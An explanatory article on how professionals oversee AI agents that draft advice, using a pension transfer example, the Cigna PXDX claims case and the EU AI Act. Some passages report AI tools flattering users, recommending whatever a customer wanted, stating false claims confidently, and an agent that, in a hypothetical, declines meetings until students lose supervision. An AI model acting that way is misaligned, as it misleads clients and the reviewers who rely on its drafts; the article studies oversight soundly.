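# Human oversight of AI agents that advise professionals

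## What an advisory agent does and where the professional comes in

An advisory agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of work on its own and drafts a recommendation for a professional to decide on. Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers, auditors and analysts use these systems to gather evidence, run calculations and draft what they will tell a patient, client or employer. The reviewer is the professional who checks the draft and takes responsibility for the advice. Most advisory agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can produce prose, code and commands to other software.

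Asked whether a client should move a pension, an agent opens the client's file, looks up the scheme's terms, runs a projection and then writes its answer. A chatbot that answers one question uses only what the question contained. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly distinguishes a basic chatbot, which produces a single output per query, from an agent, which takes many steps that nobody programmed one by one. People who ask a chatbot about money often have no adviser. According to the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, around 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few know that the formal routes to recourse will not apply.

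An automated decision system also lacks a reviewer. When a credit-scoring program declines a loan, its output is the decision. Some agents act without sign-off, such as one that rebalances an investment portfolio every night. It may do the same research as an advisory agent, but its trades go through before anyone reviews them.

The difference between an advisory agent and an unsupervised one has little to do with skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to run without the user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from capability. The same model with the same tools can be designed to stop for the user before every step or not at all. A firm could therefore turn an advisory agent into an unsupervised one by changing a permission.

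### A pension transfer, from brief to delivery

For example, a financial adviser in Britain might have a 65-year-old client with a pension from a former employer. The scheme promises her £12,000 a year for life, rising with prices. It has also offered to transfer £240,000 to a personal pension if she gives up that income, and she could invest and draw on the money as she liked. The adviser asks an agent to draft a recommendation on whether she should accept.

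These figures are invented but ordinary in size. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5940640* is a decision on a complaint by a client of the firm Quilter, which had recommended in 2024 that she move three old workplace pensions worth about £236,000. Its fees were 2.51% at the start and 1% a year after that.

The adviser first briefs the agent by stating the question and handing over the client's file, so at this stage he sees everything the agent sees. "Should she move?" and "write up the case for moving" are likely to produce different drafts. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tells firms in *COBS 19 Pensions supplementary provisions* to start by assuming that a transfer like this one will not be suitable. An adviser who leaves that out of the brief is relying on the agent to find it.

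Next the agent plans its work: read the scheme documents, value the promised income, project the personal pension, compare the two, and write up the results. Whether the adviser can change the plan depends on the product. Feng and colleagues describe how agents with increasing autonomy would handle the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. When the agent collaborates closely, the user edits the plan directly. A more independent agent takes comments and rewrites the plan itself. An agent that only seeks approvals shows the user the plan but starts work without waiting for a reply.

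During evidence gathering, the agent opens the benefit statement, the transfer offer, the charges of the proposed pension and the notes of past meetings. The adviser typically sees a list of sources, or links in the finished text, but is much less likely to see what the agent passed over. In Feng and colleagues' example, the approval-seeking agent asks the user for passwords to some databases and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. Scientists have the same worry about research agents. The American research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, and several described checking answers against the original publications because they feared subtle inaccuracies and tools that retrieve only the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis.

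The agent then does the analysis and has to decide questions that the brief probably left open. The pension recommendation can change depending on what inflation rate, time horizon and client risk profile the agent assumes, and on how it compares fees.

A small calculation shows how much hangs on them. Suppose the personal pension grows by 5% a year before charges, and at the end of each year the client withdraws what the scheme would have paid her, £12,000 in today's money. Leave tax and the initial fee aside. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation and charges, the money lasts *n* years, where

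$$240{,}000 = 12{,}000 \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

With inflation at 2% and no charges, *r* is about 2.9% and the money lasts almost 31 years, until she is 95. A charge of 1% a year lowers *r* to just under 2%, and the money lasts about 26 years. With the same charge and inflation at 3%, it lasts 22 years, until she is 87. The result also depends on where the agent stops the projection. If it stops at 85, the client has money left in all three cases, but if it runs to 95, she runs out in two of them. No single input is unreasonable, and the arithmetic is correct throughout.

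The regulator makes some of these choices. When a British firm models cash flow for a transfer, the FCA prescribes the rate of consumer price inflation and requires stress tests, so that the client can see more than one outcome. The FCA is less exact about the time horizon. The firm must plan for "a reasonable period beyond average life expectancy", so an agent has some choice over how many years to model.

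Fees are also covered by rules, but these leave some choice in how to present them. The FCA requires firms to count product, platform and adviser charges and the cost of later withdrawals, but not adviser charges that the client would pay whether or not she moved. An agent that compared only product charges would make the transfer look cheaper than it is. Even a complete comparison can look mild or alarming depending on how the charge is expressed. In the example, the 1% charge can also be stated as £2,400 in the first year, or as about five years of retirement income.

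Assessing a client's risk profile is the part of the work least like a calculation. A questionnaire score in her file may label her a "dynamic" investor, for example. That score may reflect how she feels about markets going up and down, but not how she feels about giving up a guaranteed income. The FCA treats these as separate attitudes. For the second, its factors include how much she values certainty, whether she is likely to make unplanned withdrawals from the fund, and her experience of managing investments. If a firm's risk software omits any of these factors, the firm should assess them itself. An agent that reads "dynamic" and concludes that she can do without the guarantee has made a judgment about her, even though it may look like a data point in the draft.

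The draft is often the first complete piece of the agent's work that the adviser sees. It contains a recommendation, reasons, a few charts and sometimes a list of assumptions. In *How not to fall for the AI plausibility trap*, an opinion piece for advisers, Tadhg Buckley warns that good prose doesn't show that the advice is sound. He says that an agent given a client's details and a list of approved products will generate a report "indistinguishable from competent adviser work", even where it may not fit the client. The piece doesn't report a test of this claim.

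At delivery, the adviser approves the draft, changes it or rejects it. For a pension of this kind, a qualified transfer specialist must also have given or checked the advice. The letter then goes to the client. If she transfers, she normally cannot get the old promise back.

### In the loop, or watching it

A system has a "human in the loop" when a person must act before its output takes effect, as the adviser does by approving it at delivery. Many people use the phrase more loosely, which Mitchell and colleagues explain by tracing it to several fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, the human was there to authorise a consequential action. In machine learning, the phrase covers people who label data or correct outputs for use in training. Someone who rates an agent's letters after clients have received them is in the loop only in the machine-learning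 sense.

In the looser arrangement, which engineers often call "human on the loop", the system acts without waiting for approval and a person monitors it. Feng and colleagues call the person in the stricter arrangement an approver and the person in the looser one an observer. The approver must sign off on consequential actions and help when the agent gets stuck. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. If the pension agent had sent its own letters overnight, an adviser acting as observer could have shut it down in the morning, but the client might already have read her letter.

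Below the approver on their scale come the consultant, the collaborator and the operator, each more involved in the work than the last. The scale is still in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a recent compendium, lists it next to an older scale that uses some of the same words for the AI's role. The "consultant" is the person whom the agent consults on the first scale, but the AI that the person consults on the older one. Anyone comparing two products by these labels should check whether they describe the person's role or the AI's.

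Advisory agents are a little hard to place on this scale. Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many lower-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they recommend the operator role, in which the user directs the work and the agent only assists. A pension transfer is clearly the second kind of work, but an agent that hands over a finished draft makes the adviser an approver unless he chooses to get involved earlier.

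Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A language model classified the decisions, and most of the sessions were software work, so the figures apply only roughly to financial advice. But an inflation rate typed into a line of code would probably count as execution, which people mostly leave to the agent.

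### What the products do in late 2026

Finance has the most developed range of advisory agents. In May 2026 Anthropic released ten templates for finance work. One reads company filings and updates a financial model, a second checks valuations against a firm's standards, a third reviews financial statements before an audit, and a fourth assembles identity files on new customers and passes doubtful cases to compliance staff. Anthropic states in *Agents for financial services* that users review and approve the work before it reaches a client or anyone acts on it. The templates can also run unattended on a nightly schedule, with a log of every action for compliance and engineering teams to inspect. Those teams may well not include the professional who signs the advice.

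A version for American financial advisers followed in September, with ready-made workflows, client-record updates and compliance checks (Professional Adviser, *Anthropic rolls out Claude for US financial advisers*, 2026). In November, the firms DeepVest, Asset-Map and Aidentified launched tools that start a step earlier, by scanning clients' households and portfolios for gaps and triggers, and then send their findings to the adviser for sign-off (Almazora, *Fintech bytes*, 2026).

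Altruist, an American wealth platform, makes the product closest to the pension example. Its Hazel agent drafts whole financial plans, covering retirement, tax, insurance and more, from clients' documents, emails and recorded meetings. Advisers can change savings rates or spending with the client in the room and see the plan update. Altruist told Randall (2026), in *Altruist's Hazel builds AI agent to create financial plans in minutes*, that dedicated calculation programs, not the language model, produce every figure. This should prevent many arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct a projection that stops at age 85, because the programs use whatever time horizon they are given.

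There is less independent evidence on the quality of AI advice than there is marketing. The consultancy Aon ran the cases of real pension scheme members through an AI tool and compared the output with the advice those members had received, including transcripts of the advisers' calls. The results were mixed, according to Professional Pensions' *AI will become 'significant part' of how members navigate retirement, Aon says*. mallowstreet's *Pension firms find AI useful* reports that the tool gave different recommendations on different occasions when given the same information, and that very little prompting made it recommend whatever the customer already wanted. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* adds that some calculations were oversimplified or wrong, and that the tool stated false claims with confidence. Aon has a stake in human advice, and it tested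 the tool as a scheme member would use it, not as an adviser with a specialist product would. The inconsistency is still troubling for reviewers, who normally see only one of the drafts that the same file might have produced.

Anthropic describes in its economic research how agents can take a research idea and a dataset, write and run the analysis, interpret the output and try again. In the company's coding-agent data, analysis and writing together grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions in seven months. Nesta, a British innovation charity, tried Claude as a quantitative analyst and found failures that were "invisible without domain knowledge". It also found that Claude's choice of statistical method changed with how it used the data. Often several methods were defensible, so a reviewer would have had no obvious mistake to find.

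Lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software in the Anthropic data. Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The lawyer then reads the flagged contracts, but may never check one that the script wrongly passes. In medicine, common products such as Microsoft's Dragon Copilot draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the physician corrects and signs it. The note is more a record than advice, but such software becomes an advisory agent once it also goes through the patient's history and proposes a diagnosis or the next test.

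### Why keep a professional in charge

The usual first answer is that the professional will catch errors. Aon's and Nesta's findings show there are errors to catch, and Nesta's suggest that only someone who knows the field will catch them. This answer is a claim about performance, so it could be false for a particular task. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users may make the result worse by stepping in when the material is too complex for them to follow.

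Even if the agent never miscalculated, the client's values and context would be a reason to involve a professional. The pension client may care more about leaving money to her children than about a secure income at 90, or she may have said so last year and changed her mind since her husband fell ill. The FCA requires firms to consider what a client gives up by putting one such aim ahead of another. No projection can decide for her which aim should come first, and the adviser may know things about her that aren't in her file. But an adviser who meets her for an hour once a year may have little to add to the notes.

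Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Ai2 says scientists remain responsible for work they delegate to an agent, and the same is true of the pension adviser. If his client's money runs out at 87, she can complain to his firm and then to the ombudsman, however long he spent on the agent's draft. Mitchell and colleagues find the same three concerns across policy and industry, worded slightly differently as preventing harm, putting ethical priorities into practice and complying with the law.

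## What makes oversight meaningful

The pension adviser is responsible for the letters he signs, but his signature doesn't show that he could have stopped a bad letter. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the power, knowledge, attention and motive to change a bad outcome. This definition closely follows the one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The group, made up of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, took up the question partly because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight without defining it.

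### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer does this reliably, and so is effective, if and only if he has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

Causal power is the reviewer's ability to make a real difference to what the system does or to its effects. Suppose the pension adviser notices that the agent stopped its projection at age 85, and he wants to correct it. His screen has a "return for revision" button, but the agent only produces the same letter again, and the firm's software posts it at six o'clock regardless. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of button a "pseudo-option". An option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real. The adviser does have some causal power if he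 can phone the client before she accepts the transfer, because the condition includes the system's effects.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the case, the system and the effects of stepping in. Suppose an adviser can rewrite the letter, is alert and wants the best for his client. A chart in the draft shows her money lasting "throughout retirement", but nothing on the page says the projection ends at 85, so he has no reason to intervene. He might also not know something about the client, such as that her husband has fallen ill. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it.

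A reviewer has self-control if he can choose any of the options open to him and carry it out. The adviser may have spotted the end date in the morning and know how to fix it, but after ten hours of reviewing he approves everything left in the queue, including her letter. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, and monitoring work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as things that can weaken self-control. In practice, a tired reviewer also stops reading, so he tends to lose knowledge and self-control together.

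A reviewer has fitting intentions when they mean to reduce risk and give proper weight to everyone affected. An adviser could know about the end date, have the power to change it and be fully alert, and still let the letter go out because his firm earns a yearly fee if the client transfers and nothing if she stays. Sterz and colleagues also describe a conflict that can arise without greed. A personnel manager who uses an AI system to find the best candidates, and who must also watch it for unfairness, has two jobs that can conflict. Most professionals with an advisory agent are in a similar position, since they check its drafts and also depend on it to get through their work.

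All four conditions come in degrees. "Effective" means effective enough for the context, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much that is, so their conditions can't tell a firm whether ten minutes per pension file is enough. They can help it match repairs to faults. For example, better training won't help an adviser whose button does nothing, and fixing the button won't help if the adviser wants the fee.

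### Responsibility plus the right intentions

Sterz and colleagues compress their account into a formula: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The argument runs as follows.

1. Oversight is effective when it enables someone to reduce risk.
2. A person can reliably reduce a risk if and only if some available action would avert it, she knows about the risk and the action, she can carry the action out, and she wants to.
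3. So a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets the four conditions.
4. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it.
5. So a reviewer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions.

The last step just replaces three conditions with the phrase that step 4 defines. This works only if "sufficient" knowledge means the same in both places, and it doesn't always seem to. For example, a well-meaning adviser might not know that the old pension rises with prices because he never opened the scheme documents. By step 4, his lack of epistemic access would clear him of responsibility for the bad advice, but most people would say he should have read the documents.

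One can rescue the definition by applying it to an earlier moment. When the unopened documents were on his desk, he had the power to read them, knew he should, and could have done it. He is responsible for that omission, and through it for the client's loss. But he then counts as responsible and well-intentioned even though his review of the draft had no chance of catching the error. The definition holds only if one specifies what the person is responsible for, and when.

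Two members of the original group, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, have since questioned step 4. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines one meeting after another for good reasons, and by the end of the week it has cut her students off from supervision. She did not foresee or control any of the refusals. Baum and colleagues argue that, even if she was not at fault, she must still answer for the harm by explaining and justifying the rules she gave the agent and how she checked its work. They point out that if responsibility always required control over the particular action, delegating to an agent would leave nobody responsible. Their "answerability" differs from blame, so the 2024 formula may still hold for blame, but it fails as a claim about responsibility in general.

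Employers and courts can also hold people responsible for things they could not have prevented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the legal scholar Fink's worry that the human overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for such failures. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a blueprint for law, but it does imply that a firm can't make the adviser morally responsible for a letter by printing his name at the bottom, because this gives him neither power nor knowledge.

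### Two other accounts

In the earlier debate over autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even a substantial causal contribution is not enough if the person doesn't understand what the system can do. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that every outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. In Baum and colleagues' restatement, that person understands the system's capabilities and is in a proper position to take moral responsibility.

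A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change what the system does. A firm could test this by running the pension case twice, once with a note that the client wants a secure income above all, and once with a note that she mainly wants to leave money to her children. If the recommendation and its reasoning don't change at all, the agent is probably not tracking what she wants. Baum and colleagues also use a distinction between "proximal" reasons, which are close to a single action, and "distal" ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake and merge faultlessly and still not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An agent can likewise get every figure right but give advice that doesn't serve the client's purpose.

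It is less clear whose reasons the system should track. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to remove an ambiguity in the framework. As Baum and colleagues explain his view, the system must track reasons that count in favour of an action, rather than simply whatever motivates its user. An agent that served an adviser's wish for a fee would fail this test. But some reasons may count for everybody, and we can't tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks those. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons belong to a role. The duty to a client, for example, belongs to her adviser because of his role. This reply works only where somebody holds a reasonably well-defined role, as professionals often do.

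The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues describe the person overseeing the agent, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mostly describe a system and the people behind it. An agent could track the client's needs perfectly, and a developer who understands it might satisfy the tracing condition, even if the adviser signs the agent's letters unread. A careful adviser could also correct every draft from an agent that doesn't track those needs at all, but he would do most of the work himself. The four conditions are the better test of a professional's review, because the client is relying on that professional and has never heard of the developer.

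The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices EU institutions' use of personal data, defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight separately in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when someone with the power and position to monitor the system in substance is actively involved and improves its decisions. It is effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Roughly, "meaningful" describes the reviewer's position and "effective" describes the result, though the two overlap because improving decisions is already a kind of result. The distinction still gives a natural way to describe a well-placed adviser who misses an error. He was in a position to oversee the agent meaningfully, but this time his oversight had no effect.

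### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction between formal and real authority inside a firm. Formal authority is the right to decide. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises real authority as depending on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

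Suppose the agent's draft compares a cautious fund and a balanced fund for the client's £240,000 but omits the option of keeping the old pension. The adviser thinks hard and chooses the cautious fund. He had formal authority over the whole question, but he decided only which fund to use. A British adviser should notice the omission, because the FCA tells him to start by assuming that the transfer is unsuitable. An analyst reviewing a market report has no such rule to prompt her to look for a missing option.

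It isn't always bad for an agent to have real authority. Park cites the economist Wouter Dessein's finding that delegating a decision is efficient if the two parties' preferences are close enough. But a commercial model's vendor has set many of its preferences in training. Park tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 two-option management scenarios, and compared a Meta model before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards its vendor's chosen values. After alignment, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because vendors want models to hold firm on safety and honesty. But it also means that the models fail to track legitimate reasons to change a recommendation, and an adviser can't correct this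 by rewording his brief if the model can't give the recommendation he needs.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that a person's approval is substantive only if she can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or take it to someone else. The right to ask for further checks would let the adviser request the missing comparison, but only if he notices that it is missing.

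### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system the health insurer Cigna used to review claims. PXDX checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna accepted the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. PXDX was over a decade old and much simpler than an advisory agent, but the doctors' role was similar to that of a professional who signs an agent's drafts.

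The Cigna doctors had formal authority, since many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. But according to former employees, the doctors never saw the patients' records, so they lacked epistemic access. Reviewing a case individually doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. Cigna denied one patient, himself a physician, a $350 claim for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified.

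It is harder to tell how much causal power the doctors had, because ProPublica doesn't say whether a doctor could pull one claim out of a batch and pay it. They had an incentive to work fast, because Cigna sent each of them a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) later reported similar pressure on other work. In a passage reprinted by the doctors' group PNHP, the former Cigna doctor Debby Day recalls colleagues telling her that four minutes, the time allotted for a request to approve treatment in advance, wasn't enough to do a case properly.

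The system did not satisfy tracking, because it gave the same answer whatever the patient's file contained. This is true even if, as a defender might argue, doctors exercised their judgment when the former paediatrician Alan Muney and his team drew up the list, and the later signatures were a formality. In that case, the system would satisfy tracing if Muney's team understood how it worked.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. A congressional committee and the Department of Labor opened inquiries, and patients sued. Cigna argued in court that its doctors did make the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part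 Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd made no findings about what happened, because at this stage of a case a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He also dismissed some of the legal claims. Three of the patients could not sue over the use of PXDX because Cigna gave unrebutted evidence that the system never processed their insurance claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation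 and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

### When an override needs a manager's consent

Some reviewers, unlike the Cigna doctors, know enough but lack the power to act on it. For example, a firm might let the pension adviser, who has read the file, accept a draft on his own but require consent from his manager, who hasn't read it, to override the draft. Neither of them is effective alone by the four conditions, though they may be as a pair if the manager listens to the adviser. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for one person at a time. They let several people share responsibility if each has power, knowledge and self-control, but this firm has divided the power and knowledge between two people.

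The adviser's authority depends on how often the manager agrees to his requests. If she agrees to almost all of them, he has authority in practice though not formally, but if she refuses almost all of them, his override is an option in name only. In an extreme case, the EDPS notes that the external advisory group to Ofqual, the English exams regulator, had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm it used to standardise grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

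An adviser can accept the draft with one click, but to override it he has to write out a case and defend it, so even a sympathetic manager may hear about only a few of his doubts. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand when they don't have a good explanation ready. This matters because professional doubts often begin as a sense that something is off. The EDPS adds that reviewers may also fear that the system will turn out to have been right. But having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more attentive, so it is probably sensible to ask for the same short explanation whether he accepts or overrides. The second opinion may also be worth keeping, especially if it comes from someone who knows more than the adviser, such as a transfer specialist.

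### Agreement, and reviews that change nothing

Suppose the adviser works through the pension case before he opens the agent's draft. He concludes that the client should keep her old pension, finds that the agent has recommended the same, and signs. He meets all four conditions, but the client gets the same letter she would have got without him. He adds a second opinion, which is worth more the more independent it is. If he and the agent both relied on an out-of-date note about her health, they could easily have made the same mistake.

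An adviser's approval of an AI agent's recommendation can look the same afterwards whether or not he read it. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, the computer scientist Lumbroso (2026) accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, but argues that an outsider can't tell it from a rubber stamp unless someone can state or reconstruct what would have reversed the decision. An adviser who approves a recommendation against a transfer, for example, could note that he would have considered one if the client had been seriously ill. A colleague could then check this against the file. The adviser could make up a condition, but the colleague might catch it. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

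Oversight that never changes an outcome would not be effective under the EDPS's definition, which requires a tangible impact, but it could be under Sterz and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the reviewer is able to do. Their approach is fairer to an adviser who agrees with the AI's drafts. But a long run of unchanged drafts is evidence about the adviser's ability, and one can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is.

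Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error and the adviser would catch 80% of those. He should then change 0.8% of drafts. If the errors are independent, the chance that he changes none in *n* cases is

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.8)^n = 0.992^n$$

The chance of an empty record is about 45% after 100 cases, so an empty record at that point is very weak evidence. After 1,000 cases the chance is about 0.03%. If the record is still empty, either the agent's error rate is far below 1% or the adviser is missing errors. To find out which, the firm would need to check some drafts separately or plant a known error to test whether he catches it.

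A reviewer who often changes the outcome isn't necessarily improving it. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores for defendants and were free to depart from them. Among defendants with identical scores, the judges' departures differed by race. Nobody required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed the sentences together.

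### Colleagues and institutions

Most of the accounts so far concern one reviewer and one system, but *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on sociology, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. Banks builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, financial trading and law arises from professionals' dealings with others. She reasons that professionals' ability to oversee an AI system must arise in the same way. The relationships she names are with other professionals, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect.

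An adviser who gets a fluent answer from the agent may stop asking a colleague who might have told him that the projection was too short. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. She expects professionals who rely on such models to become less tolerant of criticism, though this is conjecture. The relationship with developers matters because the adviser can work around a short projection in one letter, but only a developer can change the default for every adviser. The client is the best person to correct an agent that has taken "dynamic" to mean she doesn't mind losing a guaranteed income, if someone shows her that part of the draft.

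Sterz and colleagues wouldn't dispute most of this, since their own list of what helps or hinders a reviewer includes job design, time pressure and conflicts between roles. But they think these factors affect abilities that belong to the reviewer, whereas Banks holds that the abilities don't exist apart from the relationships. Banks's claim seems too strong, because an adviser who works alone can still read the scheme's rules and notice that a projection stops at 85.

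Even the weaker claim should change what a firm does. At Cigna, a more conscientious doctor would have made little difference as long as the process kept patients' records out of view and the scorecards measured speed. But if a firm spreads review across a team, each member may assume another has read the file. The firm still needs one person who understands the advice well enough to explain it to the client.

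## What the law and professional rules require, and who answers for bad advice

Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's argument because of the promises made to members in one insurance plan. Most professionals work under broader rules, which differ in how much weight they give to human review. In the EU, a company can't exempt an AI system from the strictest rules just by adding a human reviewer. In the United States, medical software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets a doctor check its reasoning.

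### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
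2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt.

Most of this list concerns the overseer's knowledge and power. Article 14 covers less about attention and motive, which meaningful oversight also needs. A tired adviser may understand automation bias and still approve everything in his queue, and nothing in the list would stop an adviser from approving a transfer because he wants the fee. The provider also has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what a particular product must enable is open to argument.

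*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a warning appears above every draft, but would struggle to show that an adviser had stopped noticing it. The adviser's firm, not the provider, decides how many files he reviews a day. Article 26 requires the firm to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, but it sets no minimum time per case.

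A separate duty to train staff has become weaker. Firms once had to do their best to ensure that employees knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support the development of that knowledge, and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which advisory agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Many diagnostic agents fall into this group because EU law generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as employment, credit and justice.

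The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification under that list on the purpose the provider intends for the system. A human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so a credit-scoring agent stays high-risk even if a loan officer signs off every score. The Commission treats oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems must meet.

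An agent that drafts judgments for a judge is high-risk, but the Commission excludes tools for the parties' own lawyers from the justice category because those lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. The same legal research agent could therefore fall under Article 14 when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does.

Financial advice mostly falls outside the list too. Annex III covers credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Commission reads the insurance category as including personal pensions, so an agent that helps an insurer decide whom to accept for one, and on what terms, would probably be high-risk. But the Commission doesn't count buying securities such as shares as an essential service, and it says the credit category excludes software that assesses whether a product suits a customer. If the pension adviser worked in Dublin instead of Britain,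 his agent would probably not be high-risk, even though his client's income for life could depend on it, because it neither prices the new pension nor decides whether she can have one.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four ways to qualify. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do only preparatory work. The provider itself assesses whether the system qualifies, and must document that assessment and register the system.

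Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify as "preparatory", even though a professional makes the decision afterwards. A system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance does qualify, because the officer would get the same material for any similar case. An advisory agent drafts recommendations by definition, so if its use is on the list, it almost certainly can't qualify for this exemption.

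A provider also cannot avoid the rule by splitting an agent into harmless parts. The European Commission describes a system for judges with many similar cases. The system extracts the facts from each claim, finds earlier decisions and then suggests text for the judgment. Extracting the facts would be preparatory if the system did nothing else, but the Commission assesses the system as a whole. It applies the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. Systems that profile people, by evaluating things like their economic situation or reliability, can never use the exemption.

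General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If a provider markets one as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A firm that turns a general assistant into a high-risk tool, for example by setting it up to score borrowers, can take on the provider's obligations. The guidelines would not be binding even when final, since only the EU Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the EU AI Act.

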